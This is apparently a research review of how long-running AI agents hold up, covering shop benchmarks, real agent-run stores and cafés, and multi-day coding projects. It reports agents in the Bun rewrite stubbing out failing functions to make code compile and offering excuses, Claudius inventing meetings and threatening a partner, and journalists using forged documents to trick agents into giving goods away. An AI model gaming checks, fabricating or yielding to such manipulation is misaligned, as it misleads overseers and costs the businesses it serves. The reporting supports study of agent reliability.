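An agent that acts in every window scores 100%, while one that works without a break for eleven months and then does nothing for thirty days scores 0%. The table gives net assets in thousands of RMB, with both measures averaged over three runs.

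| | Net assets, ReAct | SWR, ReAct | Net assets, Hermes | SWR, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 99.4% | 52.9 | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 45.0% | 35.6 | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 11.1% | 59.5 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 52.2% | 29.4 | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 53.3% | 42.3 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 30.6% | 16.7 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 40.6% | 24.7 | 62.2% |
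| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 10.6% | 24.0 | 17.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was almost perfectly persistent, missing only one of the 180 windows in the least active months of its three runs. Kimi K2.6 in the same harness acted in only about six of the 60 windows in its least active month. The people and the simple program both scored 100% on this measure.

Agents that stayed active more consistently did not always earn more. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct earned less than Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, even though the latter skipped more than three-quarters of its windows in its least active month. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the Sustained Window Rate and net assets is 0.31, and with so few points it could easily be zero. Agents in Hermes ended with 53% more net assets on average than agents in ReAct, but their least active months were no busier. Hermes seems to have improved what the agents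 did when they acted, without making them act more steadily.

Qwen3.7-Max's lead is uncertain. Its three runs in Hermes had a standard deviation of 55% of the mean, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct. The RMB 18,600 gap between their averages is about as large as the statistical error in Qwen's average. GPT-5.6 Sol leads when results are averaged over both harnesses.

The simple program is the best evidence that persistence matters. It can't reason about products, but it ended with RMB 24,480, beating six of the 16 combinations and finishing within about 5% of three others. Regularly replacing products that didn't sell worked better than occasional attention from a much more sophisticated system. Still, the program earned only 11% of what people did.

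GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct came closer to people's level of activity than any other combination. It kept 50 products listed and made about 10 tool calls per window, compared with 49 and 11 for the people, but it finished with less than a fifth of their net assets. It made more profit per order (about RMB 38, against their 23) but received 996 orders in the year, while the people received 9,442. Both shops were open and attended all year, so inactivity can't explain a difference that large; the people chose products that many more customers wanted.

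The Sustained Window Rate counts even a single pointless query as activity, while an agent that does a lot of careful work in every second window scores at most 50%. The researchers found that combinations with more tool calls tended to earn more, with a wide spread around the trend. This doesn't show that making more calls raises earnings, since a shop that is doing badly may also give its agent less to do.

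### How agents stop working

Several models acted on their task less often as the run went on, and this activity decline appeared in both harnesses. In ReAct, the share of windows in which Qwen3.7-Max took any action fell from 68% in the first quarter of the year to 23% in the last quarter. In Hermes, it fell from 62% to 37%. GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes was almost fully active for nine months, then dropped to 81% and 77% in the last two months.

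Not every model declined, and one that did later recovered. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active all year in ReAct, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 70% to 87% of windows every month in Hermes. Kimi K2.6 became much more active in the final two months, so its earlier drop in activity didn't mean it had lost the ability to run the shop.

As agents did less, they also did a narrower range of work. Shi and colleagues describe how an agent gradually stops looking for products, adjusting prices and investigating problems, and only reacts to news from suppliers. For Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct, checks for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34% of tool calls as its total number of calls fell. The researchers found related declines in Hermes for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

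This failure is easy to miss because each window looks reasonable by itself. The agent reads its report, sees that no supplier has raised a price, and ends the window. Meanwhile, its listings fade and demand moves to other products. An agent in MerchantBench has to decide for itself that there is something to do, and nothing in a report of recent changes prompts it to look for a better product.

In the extreme case, an agent gives up. In one Hermes run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, although it still had useful actions available. It took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows, leaving a working shop largely unattended for more than eight months. Some vending agents in 2025 had also declared their businesses dead while they still had money and stock, though Kimi K2.6 at least acted in about a third of its remaining windows.

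Shi and colleagues illustrate these failures with individual runs, so their examples establish that they happen, not how often.

### Mistakes that became policy

Some agents kept working, but from a false belief. In one Hermes run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would direct more customers to the remaining ones. Its listings fell from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In the simulation, demand for a product depends on its own price, season and visibility and on the shop's rating, but not on how many other products the shop offers, so each removal lost sales without sending customers to other products. Dropping a product with many refunds could have protected the rating, but that would not justify removing most of the products.

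Opus 4.8 kept careful notes. Across its three Hermes runs, it called its memory tool 261 times, recording dated hypotheses and marking them as validated or rejected. But even careful notes can preserve a false belief, and an agent that reads its own note months later may treat a guess as fact.

Qwen3.7-Max made a simpler error. On day 282 of one run, it misremembered the end of the year as day 285 and stopped filling empty slots, with 83 days left. It noticed only after day 285 had passed. The mistake probably did little damage because it was bound to show once that day passed. No set date would disprove Opus 4.8's theory about customers. As the shop shrank and sales fell, the agent could take the falling sales as a reason to remove more weak products. Mistakes that never produce an error message may last the longest in a run.

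### Staying on course or changing it

People changed their approach as the year went on. They started with cheap products because they had little cash, then moved to more expensive ones, and went back to cheaper, faster-selling goods when an experiment failed. In June the average product in their shops had more demand than 56% of the catalogue, and in December and January more than 80%. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 sold products in much the same price range all year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max, in Hermes, earned more in winter but lost those gains in spring.

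Shi and colleagues count the failure to adapt as a loss of "strategic coherence", which stretches the term. An agent that keeps selling hot-water bottles in April may have lost track of the season, or it may be poor at predicting what people will buy. Only losing track of the season is a failure to act consistently with what it knows. The two are easiest to tell apart when the agent has already recorded the relevant fact and then acts against it.

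RetailBench (Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) approaches the same problem through "strategy stability", a term from its title. According to Shi and colleagues, it tests whether agents gather evidence, act on it and follow up later. The agent manages a supermarket with a fixed range of 96 grocery products, so it can do well by finding a sensible plan and sticking to it. MerchantBench also requires agents to abandon plans that have stopped working, so stability alone is not enough. Opus 4.8, for example, followed its plan to shrink the shop for more than eight months.

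## What happens when an agent runs a real shop for weeks or months?

An agent running a real shop has to wait for deliveries that take days and customers who come when they like. Its history also fills with messages from people, some of whom would enjoy seeing it fail. Since early 2025, Andon Labs has set up several businesses run by agents, at first with Anthropic and later on its own. The agents kept them open for weeks or months, but with a lot of human help, and most of the businesses lost money.

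An agent running a shop can lose money because it loses track of what it has decided, because people trick it, or because it is bad at business. Only losing track is a failure of coherence, and a single anecdote often has more than one possible explanation.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and acted as its wholesaler without telling the agent. As in Vending-Bench, the agent had tools for keeping notes.

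The shop lost money, and its largest drop came from tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for one as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought a large number to sell for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. These were failures of business sense that could have happened on the first day.

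The discounts are harder to classify. Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and other customers then used the codes to argue their own prices down. One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Customers had probably kept asking, so manipulation played a part. But Claudius also went back on a sensible decision without any new reason, which is a loss of coherence.

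For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. A model can invent a fact like this in a single reply, so the error has little to do with the length of the run, except that nobody seems to have corrected it at once.

### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described talking to Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person worked there. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent became hostile and threatened to look for another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

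Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius responded by sending many e-mails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that the date was 1 April, and its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which the security team told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

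The episode began much like the derailments in Vending-Bench, with a false belief that grew when someone contradicted it. It ended in about a day because Claudius invented a false story that let it drop the belief. Claudius resumed work with an invented meeting in its notes, and if it later relied on that note, it could not have told the meeting from a real one.

Anthropic says it doesn't understand what caused the confusion or how the agent recovered. It notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For instance, Claudius was told it was using e-mail when its messages went through Slack. An agent that discovers such deception has some reason to doubt what people tell it, but that doesn't justify Claudius's claim to own a blazer.

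### A checklist and a chief executive

Other deployments did no better at the time. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's agents used tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

By December, Claudius was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the experiment's second phase, describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), revised instructions and many new tools. The agent could now browse the web, set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order. It had a database of customers and orders, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative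 profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. An agent that has to check the cost before every quote doesn't need to remember that it once lost money on tungsten cubes. Part of the improvement therefore came from the harness, which reduced the coherence the model needed.

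It is impossible to say how large that part was, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed over the same months. Claudius's customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price rather than part of it. Cash approved roughly nine in ten of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer and refused the rest, more than a hundred. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. A separate agent for custom T-shirts and other merchandise was more useful, in Anthropic's view because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

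Some mornings the staff found that the two agents, Claudius and Cash, had spent the night congratulating each other in messages about "eternal transcendence". One message celebrated nearly thirteen hours of supposed achievement. These exchanges are among the clearest losses of coherence in the project, because no customer seems to have provoked them and both agents were able to stop. They also depended on the agents being idle overnight and able to message each other, whereas a vending agent in a simulation skips the night. Anthropic eventually stopped the behaviour with firmer instructions.

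Most of the remaining failures had other causes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead. A 1958 American law forbids this, though few human shopkeepers would know that either. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the CEO agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the new CEO, and the project's overseers had to give the job back to Cash.

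### Seventy journalists and one vending machine

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try both versions. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* describes three weeks with a machine in the paper's newsroom, in an article that To Vima also published. The earlier version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules strictly while only a few people could write to it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel.

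One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a day on which everything was free. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

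After about a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. The shop started charging again, and for a while Claudius refused special requests. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine produced a forged company charter and board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them, and made everything free again.

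Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals and rules as its context window filled up. This may be true, but the same events could have happened even if its resistance to tricks had never weakened. Suppose each trick has a 2% chance of working, however long the agent has been running. If 70 people try one trick each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. Showing the forged minutes to an agent with an empty history would help show which explanation is right, but nobody has reported trying this. Until someone does, the newsroom machine is mainly evidence of how easily people could deceive these agents.

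Some failures there happened without anyone trying to trick Claudius. One morning Stern found a colleague looking for cash beside the machine because Claudius had told her it had left some there.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a brick-and-mortar shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the *New York Times*. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors, chose the stock and hired two shop assistants at $22 to $24 an hour.

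*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice published thirteen days after the opening, said that revenue was growing and that the shop had a book club. Luna also forecast a profit within three months, but the founders said this was unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Around the same time, the shop was down about $13,000, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ukrainian in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

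Many of the early mistakes were simply poor choices. Luna ordered candles in every size and scent, and scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, and the covers then turned up among the goods for sale. Errors in the work schedule closed the shop for several days. Spider's Web attributes some of the daily trouble to problems with memory and consistency, but the reports don't show whether the schedule errors came from forgetting who had agreed to work or from poor planning.

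*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a much clearer case. An employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent, Luna, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training but did not apply the policy. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

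Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), citing *Time*, adds that the employee handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's working memory. The policy was still in storage, and Luna could find it as soon as someone told it to look, but until then it had no reason to think the policy existed. The best vending agent of early 2025 had the same problem: it filled its scratchpad with summaries but never read them.

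When Luna checks photographs of the shop floor, it also keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Misreading a photograph once shows a lack of skill, but repeating the request after the clerk has dealt with it suggests that the agent either doesn't record the answer or doesn't check its records.

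By September, Luna had lost $40,000 and had $60,000 left. Five months' rent alone came to $37,500, and the shop also had to pay for wages, stock and building work. A reporter from SFGate, a local news site, found that its revenue was far below even the cost of running the model. The balance therefore probably leaves out some costs, which would make the real loss larger.

The same reporter visited on a sunny weekday and found no other customers. Perhaps Luna stocks the wrong things, or perhaps few people want to buy a soft drink from an AI by telephone when there is a clerk at the counter. A perfect memory would not fix either problem.

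### Mona's café in Stockholm

Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, manages a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. It did much worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

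Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the context window, saying that Mona completely forgets an order once it drops out. This would explain why an agent keeps buying what it already has, and possibly the bread. It doesn't explain the 3,000 rubber gloves, which arrived in one delivery according to Business Today (2026), or two purchases described in an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Later it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. Mona had remembered the spoilage but chose an unsuitable replacement.

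Andon Labs could test how much of the over-ordering comes from forgetting by showing Mona a list of its current stock and recent orders every time it acts, as Anthropic did with purchase prices for Claudius. If Mona still ordered too many napkins, forgetting would not be the main cause.

Mona works in 30-minute cycles, so a customer who writes to it may wait a while for an answer. If the cycles continue day and night, Mona ran about 10,000 of them between mid-April and mid-November, compared with 730 decision windows in a simulated year of MerchantBench. Most of Mona's cycles probably required little work, and the difficulty is noticing the few in which bread needs to be ordered.

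The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-off setup costs, and many guests came because the idea amused them. By November the café still made no profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. In its first weeks the café took roughly $200 a day, which ten purchases would match only if they averaged $20 each.

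### How much of the work people did

People did all the physical work in these businesses and made, checked or reversed quite a few decisions, although Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the businesses have no human decision-makers.

| | Time in operation | Physical work | Decisions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler | Employees challenged false claims |
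| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | Staff delivered goods and filled the machines | A person checked every purchase, and staff got the agents out of trouble with customers |
| Newsroom machine | Three weeks | A journalist received, stocked and logged all goods | Anthropic changed the model and added a CEO agent partway through |
| Luna's shop | Five months by September 2026 | Clerks ran the sales floor | Andon Labs employed the staff, handled personnel matters and pointed Luna to its own policy |
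| Mona's café | Seven months by November 2026 | Baristas made and served everything | Baristas caught unusable orders and added items to the menu |

Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store." He sometimes ignores Luna's requests because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor, though he also calls it a decent manager. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak says he likes working for Mona, partly because he can put his own ideas on the menu. He also keeps a "wall of shame" of its pointless purchases.

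This help makes it hard to judge how long an agent stays coherent. Luna's shop has been open for months, but for many of them the agent didn't apply its own attendance policy, and it might never have found the policy if Andon Labs hadn't intervened. A competent barista can also change the menu to hide a missed order from customers and from anyone who looks only at the sales figures. But people also caused some of the worst losses, and Claudius would have kept more of its money if nobody had tried to trick it.

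### One run of each

Real shops test things that simulations leave out or simplify. Customers lie for fun, clerks ignore instructions, and other people's messages make up most of the agent's history. The failures that journalists describe at Luna's shop and Mona's café also differ from those in Vending-Bench in early 2025. They are forgotten rules, repeated requests and strange purchases, and neither agent seems to have declared its business dead and stopped working. Better models may explain the difference, but it may also have helped that a person was always there to answer a confused message.

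But each shop is a single run. If Andon Labs had run Claude 3.5 Sonnet only once in Vending-Bench, the result would have looked either very good or very bad, depending on luck. Nobody can rerun Luna's five months with the same customers to test whether a larger context window would help. No human manager ran a second shop on the same street with the same $100,000, and a café with ten customers a day might fail under any manager.

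In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering its software to other companies under the name Pion, partly to allow many more such experiments. More shops would show which failures are common, but finding their causes will still require runs that differ in only one respect, which are much easier to arrange in a simulation.

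## How long do coding agents really run, and what do the long runs produce?

In 2025 Anthropic announced that one of its models had kept working for more than 30 hours, and OpenAI reported more than 24 hours for one of its own. By the summer of 2026, there were published reports of runs lasting 11 days, two weeks and 19 days. Coding runs are more useful than a café for studying coherence, because a computer can check much of what they produce. But the reported durations come from very different setups, and few involve one agent working the whole time.

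### One agent, a chain of sessions, or a crowd

In the simplest arrangement, a single agent works from start to finish, and the harness compacts the agent's history whenever the context window fills up. This is the most direct test of whether a model can stay on course, because no other agent gives it a plan or corrects it.

A harness can instead start a new session with an empty context window for each piece of work. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on building software for training AI models, describes Anthropic's version. An initial session prepares the environment and a list of features. Each later session makes a small change, tests it, and leaves notes and a saved version of the code for the next one. A session only has to work out from the files what the earlier ones did, so the project can last for days without any single session running that long.

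A harness can also run many agents on the same project at once. Sixteen agents running for one day can do up to a combined 384 hours of work, and each may start several new sessions in that time. Most of the famous long runs use both parallel agents and new sessions, so their durations are weak evidence of how long any one agent stayed coherent.

### Nineteen days on one program

The best evidence on single agents comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not read. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and bioinformatics tools.

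Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of them. The agent can run some of the tests at any time, but an average of 34% are hidden, so it can't pass by storing a table of correct answers. It also can't submit a disguised copy of the original, because its version is scored on a separate system that doesn't have the original. When Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

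The harness is deliberately simple. It gives a single agent a command line, a text editor and a tool for running the visible tests, and it uses compaction to let the agent continue beyond its context window.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent worked about 6 to 49 times as fast. It did not technically solve the task, because the benchmark requires a perfect score. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates.

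An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. It evidently failed, since The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that no model solved any of the large programs. The run lasted about 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only about ten times as much. A slower or cheaper model, or long waits for tests to finish, could explain the difference, and none of these would be evidence about coherence.

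The Decoder's headline refers to wall-clock time. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 466* that AIs could "complete week-long programming tasks", but "week-long" there refers to the time a human would need. The gotree agent did weeks of human work in just over half a day.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a 56% solve rate for Opus 4.7, the highest when the benchmark launched in June. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs, so the overall rates depend heavily on how many small programs the benchmark contains. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

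Even failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. An agent that had derailed early, as some vending agents did, would be unlikely to get that far. Even a nearly correct rebuilt program can miss a perfect score. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each of 2,000 independent tests, it would pass them all only about 14% of the time. Most failures therefore look like unfinished or slightly wrong work. The scores don't show whether an agent missed the last details because they were hard or because it had lost track of them.

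The programs are open source, so the originals were probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the ten small programs. Each model gets three attempts at 30 tasks (15 programs, each in two programming languages), with at most 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The leaderboard's scores aren't comparable with the 56%, and the time limit would have ended the 19-day run before it was half over.

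### Seventy loops on a video game

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds long runs out of short sessions. In each loop, a planner chooses a small improvement, a developer makes it, and a tester examines a frozen copy of the result. All three are separate calls to the same model. The code and the tester's report pass to the next loop.

They also compared these loops with one agent that continued the same session. Both used GPT-5.5 to build 45 small games, which the benchmark scores from 0 to 100.

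| Development passes | One continued session | Loops of fresh sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 71.5 |

After three passes, the loops led by 13.3 points. They used a third more tokens, but two loops also beat three continued passes while using fewer tokens. The loops already led by 10.1 points after the first pass, before the other agent had continued anything. Most of the advantage must therefore come from how each pass plans and tests its work. At most about three points can come from what happens between passes, so the 13.3-point lead is not strong evidence for fresh sessions.

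Feedback between loops did help. When the planner no longer received the tester's reports, the score after three loops fell by 6.3 points.

For a longer run, Yan and colleagues gave the system a requirements document and an empty folder, and asked it to build a first-person shooter with a five-minute bomb-defusal mission. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the game for several days and had completed 70 loops when they analysed the run. People intervened only to restore network or model access.

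The result was a playable game with a story, combat and sound. The system recorded 81 issues and closed 65. It had to reopen 17 issues because a later change broke something that had worked. Unfinished issues piled up during the first 27 loops, and the backlog began to fall only after loop 49, when the system was adding fewer features. These counts rely on the tester, which is the same model as the developer and may overlook the same things.

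### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code written in C into instructions a processor can execute. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

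A short script starts a new session whenever an agent finishes one, and no agent coordinates the others. In each new session, the agent starts in a fresh environment, reads the progress files and claims a task by writing a text file to a shared folder. When it finishes, it merges its changes with those of the other agents and removes its claim.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, which produced an average of about 70,000 output tokens each. Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock for the two weeks, the average session would have lasted about 2.7 hours. The run is therefore evidence that many agents could take over from one another every few hours.

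The agents also needed some help from Carlini, although he left the coding to them. He put most of his effort into the tests and the environment, and changed both when the agents got stuck. For example, when the agents first tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. The agents could then find different bugs in different files and work in parallel again.

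The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites that Carlini tried. But it relies on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produces runs less efficiently than GCC's does with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. In a review published by Modular, Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, compares Carlini's compiler to something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

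Carlini had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Better models evidently got further, though he also improved the tests as he went.

### A browser that "kind of works"

In January 2026 Cursor, a programming software company, had a swarm of AI agents build a web browser. Cursor's chief executive claimed that the system ran for a week without human intervention and that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*).

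Cursor reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked at a time and wrote over a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in a post of the same name, explains that some agents planned, others carried out the tasks, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Cursor also reports a run of more than three weeks in which agents moved its own product from one interface framework to another.

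The amount of code is a poor measure of its quality. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a copy of Willison's post, describes a garbled tab name and a Google home page with badly styled buttons, one with a huge plus sign beside it. A judge agent had to decide whether this was good enough, and another model's opinion is a much weaker check than a test with a known correct answer. Willison had predicted that existing browser test suites would make such a project far easier.

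Cursor found that the choice of model matters for very long work, and says OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models were much better at staying focused and avoiding drift. Osmani attributes long runs mainly to the harness. Cursor's experience suggests that he underestimates the model's role, though this is a developer's impression rather than a measurement.

### Bun in eleven days, with one engineer

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the work took 11 days, used up to 64 agents at once and would have cost around $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents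 used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for them. For most of the 11 days, he watched their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so he forbade those commands. Later, while trying to get the code to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He then had the reviewing agents reject elaborate excuses for workarounds.

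At least two reviewers checked each change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had to look for ways it was wrong. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

Sumner says Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has used the result since June, and Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own installation. After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and the team fixed them all.

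One regression is a clear case of lost coherence. An agent set a storage limit to a temporary value and noted in a comment that a later phase would replace it, but that never happened. As a result, the new version could store only about 270,000 file names, down from 8.4 million, and real projects hit the limit. Neither the tests nor the reviewers had caught the omission.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

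In August 2026, agents produced the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and used about six billion output tokens. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs whose software verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. A proof had been known since the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was to write it out without gaps, which mathematicians had expected to take years.

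The first attempts failed because the agents quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, Prove2Me arranges mathematical statements in a tree linked by proofs. Agents can use this shared record to see which theorems still need proof and what depends on them, without having to remember what happened days ago. Prove2Me also made checking faster and let agents search for existing results. The shared record addresses the failure that Anthropic describes, but these changes all came at once, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the record.

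Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the project. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other Lean code and no mathematics. They sometimes commented on priorities, for instance by asking for one part of the proof soon. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements early.

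On the third day, an agent was planning to use a claim about certain functions when another agent pointed out that the claim was wrong. The first agent checked the calculation, agreed and gave up its approach. The vending agents with the missing deliveries had no one to correct them. But Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts, so we can't tell from them how often agents ignored such corrections.

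Lean and two independent programs checked the finished proof. Software also confirmed that its final statement matches the accepted formulation of the theorem, since a proof of a slightly different statement would not count. The proof is more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematical library and is not yet in a form that the library would accept.

### The runs compared

| | Arrangement | Wall-clock time | Cost or size | What people did | Main check |
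|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | One agent with compaction | 14 hours | $251 | Nothing during the run | Visible and hidden tests |
| Large MirrorCode program | One agent with compaction | 19 days | $2,600 | Nothing during the run | Visible and hidden tests |
| Shooter game | Chain of fresh sessions | Several days | 70 loops | Restored network and model access | Tester agent |
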